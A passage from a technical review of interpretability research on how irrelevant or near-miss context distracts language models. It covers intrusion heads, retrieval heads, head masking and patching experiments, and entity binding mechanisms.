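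The false statements in this test contradict the answer ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), so larger models may resist them simply because they know the answer better. The false statements in *Llama See, Llama Do* were about another subject, so knowing the answer gives no reason to doubt them.

Liu and Chu tested newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. Whole-sentence entrainment fell moderately with size. For example, Qwen3's entrainment on opinion statements fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Entrainment also fell for true statements about other subjects, which agrees with the table, but it rose slightly for false statements about the queried subject. The difference in measures may explain this, because only the last word of "Tokyo is part of France" is false, and a sentence average also includes the words before it.

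### What zeroing a head can show

These ablations show that the selected heads together contribute to the distractor's advantage on the prompts tested. Ablating random sets of the same number of heads did not reduce that advantage, so the reduction isn't a general result of damaging the model.

The ablation experiments don't establish what any of the heads normally does. A head could copy the distractor's token. It could carry a signal, such as "the answer is a city", that later layers use to promote every city in the prompt. Or it could do something unrelated to context that happens to favour the distractor. Zeroing the head would lower the distractor's logit in all three cases. Part of the effect may also come from the abnormal state that zeroing creates.

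A head may still play a role even if it isn't in the selected set. Niu and colleagues suggest that their repeated searches may have found different sets because other heads can take over from missing ones.

Testing whether a head copies requires changing what it reads. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the value vector at one position with that of a different word while keeping the attention weights fixed. The output of their copying heads shifted toward the new word, as expected if they copy. However, when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence, zeroing eight such heads changed the correct token's logit by less than 0.12 points in all five models. Copying may explain why the distractor's score rises, but the fall in the correct answer's score must come mostly from something else.

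## Intervention experiments: heads that weaken the correct answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* mainly examines why the score of "Berlin" itself drops when "Computers are useful." comes before the Germany query. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five base models (models without instruction tuning), using short unrelated sentences and longer unrelated paragraphs as prefixes.

With short prefixes, the strongest competing token in Llama-3.1-8B fell nearly as far as the correct token. With long prefixes, the correct token's lead shrank by 0.7 to 1.3 points in all five models.

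### Three steps that don't explain the loss

At the token "Germany", feed-forward blocks add information associated with the country to the residual stream. To test whether an irrelevant sentence interferes with this step, Kukreja and colleagues projected the blocks' outputs onto words associated with the subject and subtracted the same measure for another subject's words. The difference was positive in all five models and hardly changed when an irrelevant sentence came first. The models also relied on these outputs in both cases. Cancelling them in the early layers lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.10 to 5.46 points without the irrelevant sentence and by 3.05 to 4.60 points with it.

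Feed-forward blocks likewise add computer-related words at "Computers". Copying heads then carry distractor words to the final position, and some write a blend of several words. The researchers modelled each head's output as a mixture of the prefix words, weighted by attention, and compared it with mixtures in which the weights were shuffled among the words. The correct weights fitted the real output better than the shuffled ones in two to seven of ten copying heads per model, compared with at most one of ten control heads. The fit was loose, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25, so these heads mostly write something else. Zeroing copying heads barely changes the correct answer's logit.

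In the third step, middle-layer heads read answers from the context. When the prefix states the answer, these heads put 19% to 27% of their attention on it, compared with about 1% on unrelated filler. The contrast is partly due to the researchers choosing heads that attended little to irrelevant text. But the heads also attended strongly to a city such as "Madrid" in a sentence that wasn't about capitals. They would therefore probably read the year in a near miss such as the Harwick Tunnel passage, even though they attend little to a sentence about computers.

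### Restoring outputs and blocking reads

The damage nevertheless shows up in the middle layers. Kukreja and colleagues took the attention heads in the middle third of each model and replaced their outputs at the final position with those from the bare query, leaving the prefix in the prompt. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. These are the results for long prefixes:

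| Model | Loss of correct logit | Restored | Loss of lead over competitor | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.88 | 54% | 1.20 | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.57 | 60% | 0.73 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | −6% | 0.79 | 17% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.23 | 71% | 0.90 | 86% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.72 | 53% | 1.26 | 66% |

The researchers then blocked the same heads from attending to the prefix at the final position. This raised the correct logit by at most 0.17 points, whereas restoring the heads' outputs had raised it by about one point in Llama.

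Blocking a head removes only what the head reads directly from the prefix. A state copied from a clean run carries the effects of all the clean computation before it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), so restoring a head's output also undoes changes that the prefix caused in earlier layers, including changes to the question's own tokens.

Kukreja and colleagues restored the clean values of everything that attention and feed-forward blocks wrote at the final position in the first third of the layers, which recovered at most 22% of the loss. The final position then entered the middle layers in its clean state, so most of the harm must reach it later. Little of that harm seems to come from the final position attending directly to the prefix in the middle layers. The question's tokens, which have also attended to the prefix, are the most likely remaining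 source. There could also be two routes that each do the damage alone, in which case blocking just one would change little.

Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the distractor would be a more direct test. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The researchers asked about one image while showing five irrelevant ones, and found 2,323 questions that the model got wrong only when the extra images were present. Blocking the answer position from attending to those images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 3% of the errors. Blocking all text tokens, including the question's, corrected 47% and made only 5% of the model's correct answers wrong. Images may behave differently from passages, but the result fits the idea that the distractor affects the answer through the question's tokens.

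Restoring the middle layers is not a practical remedy because it requires a second run without the prefix and also reduces the benefit of useful context. When the prefix contained the answer, the restoration removed 33% to 87% of that benefit.

### Scoring individual heads

To find a more selective target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

s(h) = average over prompts of aₕ · max(0, cₕ − cₕ′)

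Here aₕ is the share of the head's attention from the final position that goes to the irrelevant prefix, and cₕ and cₕ′ are the head's direct contributions to the correct token's logit without and with the prefix. If a head puts 40% of its attention on "Computers are useful." and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, its score for that prompt is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The researchers call the twenty highest-scoring heads in each model intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of them is among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities in *Llama See, Llama Do*, though twenty heads chosen at random would include only 0.7 of those on average.

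The score counts drops in a head's contribution and ignores rises, so a head whose contribution merely varies a lot can also rank highly. An intervention gives better evidence that the selected heads matter. Replacing their outputs at the final position with those from the bare query restored 18% to 93% of the lost logit in the four models other than Qwen, while twenty random heads restored at most 5%. In Qwen, it restored 74% with long prefixes. (Short prefixes had raised Qwen's correct logit, so there was no loss to restore.)

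### The prefix part and the rest

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so it splits exactly into two parts:

o = P + U

The table shows how a short irrelevant prefix changes the direct contributions of twenty heads per model. The researchers chose these heads by intrusion score after excluding the strongest retrieval heads. P is the part that comes from the prefix, and U is the part that comes from everything else, including the question and the token that marks the beginning of the text.

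| Model | Correct token, through P | Correct token, through U | Distractor words, through P | Distractor words, through U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

P increases support for the distractor's words but has almost no direct effect on the correct token. The correct token loses support because U weakens. In Llama and Mistral, this loss is very small compared with the fall in the correct token's final logit, so these heads' direct contributions account for little of that fall.

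Some heads do directly lower a token's logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies one such head in each of three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, in a task where the model should avoid repeating a name. These heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, with direct contributions between −2.1 and −7.3. The prefix part of the intrusion heads has no comparable effect on the logit of "Berlin".

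In GPT-2 XL, U probably shrinks because the prefix takes attention weight from the question. The words that express the relation, such as "capital", lost 9 percentage points of attention. In Llama and Mistral, the prefix gained 9 and 10 points, but nearly all of them came from the beginning-of-text token, which is an attention sink. The largest loss of support in these two models was in what the heads read from the final position itself, so the content at that position had probably changed before the heads read it.

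It is also unclear how much of the loss depends on the prefix's content. Kukreja and colleagues compared irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of the same length. The distractor's words still gained more from the irrelevant prefixes than from the filler. But only Qwen and GPT-2 XL showed less support from the heads for the correct token than with filler, and only when the prefixes were long. In the other conditions, any text before the question may weaken these heads' support about as much.

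### How masking changes a head's output

Masking the prefix in a head removes P and strengthens U, because the remaining weights must again sum to 1. If the prefix had a share *a* of the attention weight, U grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so the head's output changes by

U/(1 − a) − (P + U) = −P + (a/(1 − a))·U

Suppose a head gives the prefix 20% of its attention (a = 0.2). P adds 0.4 to the logit of "Computers" only, and U adds 0.6 to the logit of "Berlin" only. Masking the prefix removes the 0.4. It also increases U's contribution to "Berlin" by a/(1 − a) × 0.6 = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, from 0.6 to 0.75.

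If the prefix had only diluted the head's attention, masking would return the output to exactly what it was without the prefix. But masking can't undo changes that the prefix made to the question tokens' representations in earlier layers. The formula also assumes that the head's inputs stay fixed, but masking several heads at once changes the inputs to heads in later layers.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Removing P accounted for most of the reduction in the distractor's logit, which fell by 0.14 to 0.57 points with short prefixes. The combined effect on the correct answer was small in the four larger models, where its probability changed by −2% to +7% in relative terms. In GPT-2 XL, it rose by 8% with short prefixes and 32% with long ones.

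### Masking ten heads on longer tasks

For the practical test, the researchers selected about ten heads in each of the four larger models, roughly 1% of the total, again excluding retrieval heads. They chose the heads once, on factual recall, and blocked them from reading the context at the final position in four other tasks:

- *GSM-DC*, the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, adds irrelevant quantities of the same kind as those in an arithmetic problem. One problem asks how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has and also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus.
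- *GSM-IC* is the set of altered arithmetic problems from Shi and colleagues.
- *HotpotQA* asks questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs, to which the researchers added up to eight others. In the dataset's standard version, described by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, a search with the question as the query supplies the eight distractors, which makes them near misses.
- *PubMedQA*, introduced by Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, asks yes/no/maybe questions about a biomedical abstract. The researchers added up to four irrelevant abstracts.

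GSM-DC, HotpotQA and PubMedQA use distractors from the question's domain, as does GSM-IC in its on-topic sentences. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

| Task | Ten heads masked | Top twenty masked, including retrieval heads | Clean state patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
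| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

These gains are surprisingly large given how little masking helped factual recall. In Llama, masking ten heads raised the correct logit on that task by only 0.009 points with short prefixes and 0.015 with long ones, compared with losses of 1.45 and 1.88. Masking the top twenty raised it by about 0.15, but recovered only about half as much accuracy on the four tasks as masking ten. Kukreja and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the retrieval heads in the larger set, which the model needs to read evidence. Even so, the effect on factual recall poorly predicts the effect on longer tasks.

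The averages also hide an odd pattern. This is the accuracy on HotpotQA:

| Model | No added paragraphs | Four added | Four, masked | Eight added | Eight, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% | 42% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% | 46% | 22% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% | 36% | 18% | 38% |

The mask made little difference with four distractors, but with eight it recovered more than half of the loss in every model. Similarly, on PubMedQA, it had no effect in Mistral or Qwen with two added abstracts, but with four it recovered 75% of the loss in Mistral and 87% in Qwen. The proposed mechanism does not predict that the mask would help more when there are more distractors.

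Small samples may be partly responsible. On both tasks, every accuracy without a mask is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions, while the masked accuracies include odd percentages. The masked and unmasked runs may therefore have used different sets of questions. The average for PubMedQA is 63.3% in the paper's main results but 45.3% in an appendix that includes only conditions tested with all three interventions. The researchers don't report results for masking ten random heads on these tasks, a comparison that would show how much of the gain depends on choosing intrusion heads.

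The last column of the results comes from a much broader intervention. At every generated token, with only two layers left, the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the final position with its state from a run without the distractors. By that point, the state already contains nearly everything that determines the next token, so high recovery is expected and doesn't show where the damage arose. The method also can't be used as a defence, because anyone who can run the model without the distractors could use the answer from that run.

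### Using the mask without knowing what is relevant

The ten-head mask needs no clean run when the model answers a question, but it requires access to the model's attention and choosing heads for each model. Someone must also specify which tokens count as context. The mask doesn't distinguish evidence from distractors, so it blocks the chosen heads from reading either and leaves other heads to read the evidence.

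When the context contained only the evidence, masking twenty heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability slightly, by at most 0.024. When an irrelevant sentence came before the evidence, masking both reduced the correct answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the mask on longer tasks only in base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B shares about 13 of its top 20 intrusion heads with the base model. In the instruction-tuned version, masking ten heads on factual recall raised the correct answer's logit by 0.006 with short prefixes and lowered it by 0.017 with long ones.

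The researchers also identified the heads with unrelated text. In every model, recomputing the scores on the four longer tasks gave at least nine of the same ten heads, so the ranking seems to hold for distractors from the question's domain. But the explanation may not apply as easily. In factual recall, the model has already learned the answer, so U contains support for "Berlin" that masking can amplify. In the Harwick Bridge prompt, a head that attends to both the gold passage and the near miss has the right and wrong years in P, and masking the context removes both.

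## Tracing retrieval heads to the passage they copy from

Retrieval heads are the most likely to attend to both Harwick passages, since they find the needed text in the context and copy it to the output. They can copy a wrong year as easily as a right one. A few of them also rank as intrusion heads, though Kukreja and colleagues left these few out of the ten-head mask.

### One question and two passages

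Suppose again that the model has written "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in" and is about to produce the year. For simplicity, treat each year as a single token and follow one retrieval head, with invented numbers:

1. The head forms a query at the final position from the recent words and from what earlier layers have added about the question.
2. It compares the query with the keys. The key at 1931 matches on "Bridge", and the key at 1958 matches on "opened to traffic in". Say that 1931 scores 5 and 1958 scores 6.
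3. Softmax gives 1958 *e* times as much weight as 1931. If the two years together hold 74% of the head's weight, 1931 gets 20% and 1958 gets 54%.
4. The value and output matrices raise the logit of whatever token the head reads. If full attention to a token would add 10 points, the head adds 2.0 points to 1931 and 5.4 to 1958.

The model now answers 1958 unless other components favour 1931 by more than 3.4 points. None of these steps checks whether the passage answers the question. The word "Tunnel" helps only if it lowers the score at 1958, which requires the model to have linked that year to the tunnel. The surrounding text seems to matter for finding the right token. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that late layers can copy an entity from the prompt, but only if they can attend to its context.

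Retrieval heads copy whatever text they attend to, whether or not it is relevant. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) inserted the title of a famous poem at a random point in a short biography and raised the retrieval heads' attention weights on it. Although the title answered no question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93% on reproducing it, compared with 16% when the researchers altered random heads instead. Mistral-7B scored 97% and Gemma-2-9B scored 87%. Any selectivity must therefore come from where the heads attend, which the researchers set by hand in this experiment.

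### Scoring heads by what they copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head's most-attended position was in the needle and held the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

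One of their needles recommends what to do in San Francisco and includes the words "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". If those ten words were the whole needle and each were one token, a head whose attention peaked on the word being copied only when the model wrote "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park" would score 3/10, or 0.3.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Switching off the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less damage. With some of the retrieval heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced F1, a measure of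 word overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%.

They also saw models return irrelevant text when no heads were masked. In those cases, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong section. This is an early report of the failure in the Harwick example, though the evidence is only correlational.

The copy score is weak evidence of how well a head resists passages that nearly match the right one, because Wu and colleagues used a needle unrelated to the surrounding text, so no other passage competed with it. An average score can also hide which heads matter at a given token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds that the set of active retrieval heads changes from one generated token to the next, and that other heads can't replace those active at that moment.

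### Scoring heads by how they find evidence

A head can help find a passage without copying from it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each head by the total attention weight that a question token puts on the gold passage, averaged over the question's tokens. The method needs labelled passages but no answers, and 70 questions about long chat histories were enough to select the heads.

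In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by copy score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copy-based heads caused a much smaller decline, even though the needle test was used to define them.

High attention to the gold passage still doesn't mean that a head can tell it from a near miss. Suppose head A puts 30% of its weight on the gold passage and 40% on a near miss, while head B puts 20% on the gold passage and 5% on the near miss. Zhang and colleagues' score ranks A higher, although A reads mostly the wrong passage. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, proposed a score that penalizes this:

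score = exp(g/t) / (exp(g/t) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/t))

Here g is the head's attention to the gold passage, nⱼ is its attention to near miss j, and t is a temperature. With t = 0.1, the value used for Llama and Qwen, head A scores 0.27 and head B scores 0.82.

Tran and colleagues used questions with one gold passage and 49 near misses to select eight heads per model, then ranked search results by how much attention these heads gave them. The difference was largest on Quora, a test of finding duplicate questions among many nearly identical ones. The table shows a ranking score out of 100.

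| Heads used | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Granite-3.2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 81.1 | 78.7 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Eight, chosen by attention to gold | 71.5 | 74.6 | 61.0 | 79.8 |
| Eight, chosen by contrast | 85.2 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 |

In all four models, the heads that attended most to gold passages ranked near-duplicates worse than the average of all heads did. Selecting heads by contrast removed most of this deficit, except in Granite. But even the contrastive heads made the ranking worse than the search engine's original order, which scored 86.7 on this test.

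Both scores could also be high for heads that attend to certain positions regardless of their content. To rule this out, *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) replaces the evidence with material of the same size from another document and measures how far attention to those positions falls.

### Scoring heads by what they write

Attention-based scores leave out the value-output half of a head, which the logit-contribution score of Gema and colleagues includes. For each position a head reads, the score multiplies the attention weight by the amount that the value and output matrices add to the correct answer's logit. It sums these products over the evidence and subtracts the average for an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

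In their illustration, the answer is the name Yuki, and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the evidence. One head puts 30% of its attention weight there but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The other puts 8% there and adds 1.3 points. An attention-based score therefore ranks the first head higher, while the logit-contribution score ranks the second higher. Copy scores do especially badly on such questions because the token a head attends to rarely matches the one the model outputs. The top head's average copy score fell from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

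Replacing the queries of the top five heads lowered Qwen3-8B's overlap with the correct NoLiMa answers from 0.401 to 0.321, while replacing those of the top five copy-based heads left it nearly unchanged at 0.406. Altering 50 heads also reduced accuracy on two tests the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story full of irrelevant events. Recall of learned facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal.

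The advantage reversed on MuSiQue in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B, where altering the copy-based heads did more damage. An attention-only version of the score did nearly as well in some models and better in Gemma-3-27B.

A more basic problem for studying distraction is that the score counts only what a head adds to the correct answer, on questions the model answered correctly. If a head reads 1958 in the near miss and raises the logit of 1958 by five points, its score doesn't drop, because that logit isn't part of the calculation. Tran and colleagues penalize heads for reading the wrong passage but don't measure what the heads write. A score suited to distraction would need to account for both which passage a head reads and what it writes.

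### Heads that read the context and heads that recall facts

A wrong answer may also come from the model's memory. To separate the two sources, Kahardipraja and colleagues compared questions asked with a passage in which a false answer replaced the true one to questions asked without a passage. They traced each answer's logit backward through the network, dividing the credit among the components of each layer. They classified the 100 heads that received much more credit with the passage as in-context heads, and the 100 that received much more credit without it as parametric heads, which recall stored facts.

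In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 20 heads of the appropriate kind reduced the share of the expected answer that the model reproduced by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Switching off 20 in-context heads hurt performance about as much as switching off 100 heads chosen by attention. With its parametric heads switched off, the model followed the false passages slightly more often. But switching off in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, apparently because some of these heads process the question.

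The researchers therefore split the in-context heads into task heads, which draw mainly on the question's tokens, and retrieval heads, which draw on the answer's tokens in the passage. Task heads are most active in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. When they recorded the task heads' outputs for a question and inserted them into a prompt that contained only another person's biography, Llama answered the question about that person 95% of the time, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads. A model could therefore copy from the wrong passage because its retrieval heads matched the question to the text badly or because its task heads passed on a distorted version of the question.

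They also tried to trace each answer to its source. A linear probe on the retrieval heads' outputs classified answers as taken from the passage or recalled from memory, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.98 (chance is 0.5). The heads' combined attention then located the copied token in 97% of cases in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. However, each prompt had only one passage, so these results don't show whether the method can distinguish a gold passage from a near miss.

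Two other studies suggest caution about such tracing. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds a small set of heads that reliably point to the source of an answer, but these heads still attend strongly to the answer in the context when the model is answering from memory. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tests several general methods for marking the words an answer is based on and finds that, in longer contexts, they often mark nearby entity names instead of the answer the model copied.

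### Attribution graphs of wrong answers

Retrieval heads are only the last part of the path from a passage to an answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, mapped more of that path with attribution graphs, which they built as follows:

1. They replaced each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a trained substitute that represents the block's work with a small number of active units.
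2. They froze the attention weights and normalization at their values from the original run. The network is then linear in the units' activations, so the answer's logit can be split into a sum of contributions.
3. They added up the contributions by token. Each node in the graph is a token at a particular layer, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.

For each of three question sets that require several passages, the study compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B. The graphs of wrong answers had shorter chains and fewer connections, and more of their flow passed through a single node. On MuSiQue, wrong answers relied more on early layers and correct ones on roughly layers 8 to 18. A classifier trained on the graphs detected wrong answers about 11.5% more accurately than the model did when asked to judge itself. Because the correct and wrong answers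 came from different questions, some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were.

The researchers then used 667 questions whose context mixed supporting and irrelevant passages. More of the contribution flowed among the question's tokens when the model answered correctly, while more flowed from the question to answer tokens taken from the retrieved text when it answered wrongly. They conclude that the model went wrong by relying on text that superficially matched the question before it had properly processed the question itself. This fits the evidence from Kukreja and colleagues that much of the harm from a distractor passes through the question's tokens.

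To test the idea, Guo and colleagues multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved the influence of the retrieved text in early layers. In later layers, they multiplied the question's influence on the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. Because all three changes were active at once, the result doesn't show which one helped.

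The graphs also can't show that a retrieval head read a near miss. With attention frozen, they can't show why a head read one passage rather than another, and the category "answer tokens taken from the retrieved text" covers both supporting and irrelevant passages.

### Changing what the heads read

A direct test would be to find a retrieval head that is copying an entity from a near-miss passage, change that head, and see whether the answer changes. Such tests are rare, and the evidence for ordinary retrieved passages is incomplete.

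Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, come closest to tracing retrieval heads to the passage they copy from. They gave Llama-3.2-3B one gold document and 19 retrieved distractors that lacked the answer. They ranked heads by attention to the gold document while the model wrote its answer. When the answer was right, the top head put 29% of its attention on the gold document and 12.5% on the distractor that received the most. When the model got a question wrong with all 20 documents but could answer it from the gold document alone, the figures were 10.6% and 20.2%. The next four heads showed the same reversal.

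They then changed the attention of the top 20 heads. If a head gives the gold document a share π of its attention weight, the intervention replaces π with π^τ and rescales the other weights so that the total remains 1.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, no change | 0.59 |
| Top 20 heads shifted toward the gold document (τ = 0.1) | 0.916 |
| Top 20 heads shifted away from it | 0.320 |
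| Gold document only | 0.847 |
| 19 distractors only | 0.276 |

Changing up to 20 random heads, with a milder τ of 0.3, had almost no effect. Where the 20 retrieval heads attend therefore largely determines whether the model finds the answer.

However, the shift is drastic with τ = 0.1, where the evidence's share rises from 10.6% to 80% and a distractor's falls from 20.2% to 4.5%. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading more of the evidence from that of reading less of the distractor. Accuracy was also higher than with the gold document alone, so the intervention does more than undo distraction, probably by guiding where the model looks. The comparison also doesn't establish that the wrong answers came from the distractor the model read most.

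In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained small vectors that, when added to the heads' queries and keys, increase attention to relevant text without that text being marked. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. Most of the added attention came from the attention sink, and attention to the distractors stayed the same or grew slightly. At least some of the errors therefore occur because the heads attend too little to the evidence, and these can be corrected without reducing attention to the distractors.

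*Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) reports similar evidence for sparse attention, in which each token can read only selected blocks of the context. On a test with many keys in the prompt, most errors came from a few heads whose selected blocks left out the needed one. Giving those heads full attention recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Other work shows wrong content entering the output, but without the decisive intervention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) found that as the number of documents grew, the wrong documents' contribution to one attention layer's output rose from 0.28 to 0.87 of the whole output's size. With 10,000 documents, the model gave 78 different answers to 100 queries, so it was retrieving various wrong documents rather than falling back on a default. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocked individual heads from reading earlier mentions of similar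 codes in a task with a very large set of possible outputs. The heads acted through those mentions, but the paper concludes that whether they read the near miss's identity is "not established".

The clearest demonstration of a head copying the wrong entity comes from a much simpler task. *Copying Before Suppression* examines a stage of training when small models do worse than chance because they wrongly favour a repeated name. The researchers replaced the outputs of the heads involved and, separately, swapped the name represented at the position those heads read from. The heads' contribution followed the substituted name, so they were carrying the name's identity and not just signalling repetition.

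## Swapping internal states: how a model finds the entity asked about

Retrieval heads copy a name from the prompt into the answer, but this copying doesn't explain how the model selects one name among several. To answer "Ann" to the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model needs an internal link, which researchers call binding, that joins Ann to pie and keeps both apart from Pete and jam.

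A binding mistake produces an answer that looks right. The model gives a person's name from the prompt, as the question requires, but it takes the name from the wrong clause and answers "Pete". Giving the tunnel's year for the Harwick Bridge would be the same kind of mistake. In a task with competing variables, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that 65% to 100% of errors came from choosing the wrong candidate, depending on the model and the distance. In the remaining errors, the model didn't answer with any candidate.

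### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models tag related words with a shared marker, which they call a binding ID. One of their prompts says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. On their account:

1. The model assigns one ID to the first pair and another to the second. The IDs don't depend on what the pairs contain.
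2. It adds the first ID to its internal states at "Alice" and "France", and the second to those at "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the two countries' IDs. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the names' IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

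IDs that lie close together are hard for the model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical IDs, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance for two candidates. But their prompts contained only two or three pairs, so the natural IDs were unlikely to be crowded together. They also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

Later work linked the IDs to order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) shifted the state of the first entity in a list along a single direction. One step changed the model's answer about that entity from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", as if the entity had moved down the list. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes similar ordering IDs in short stories. The common view then was that a model finds the clause the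 question is about by its position in the list and reads the answer from that clause.

### Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this view on longer lists and concluded that models combine three mechanisms:

- The *positional* mechanism uses the clause's place in the order of mention.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question to find the clause that contains it.
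- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, which the model has already picked up through the word in the question.

A model that can attend only to earlier words needs something like the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, because that word comes later. But the state at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the state at "tea" in the question can retrieve that pointer and pass it on.

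Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore built pairs of prompts in which they would disagree:

> Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
>
> Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then used activation patching to replace the last token's residual stream in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model finished the run with the original text but the other question's instructions for finding the answer.

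| Mechanism | What the inserted state specifies | Matching clause in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | The clause with "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | – | Tim loves tea | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, since the inserted state might already contain it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they swapped the state at the chosen layer, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. At the chosen layer, the state apparently holds a pointer that has no target in the original prompt.

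They also blocked the last token from attending to the entity in the question and the word after it, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 8%. The information used to find the answer therefore reaches the last token through the question's own tokens. The damage that Kukreja and colleagues measured from irrelevant prefixes most likely takes the same route.

### Lists of twenty

The swaps covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two tasks, such as finding which box holds an object, and two of the models did all ten tasks. The lists had up to 20 clauses.

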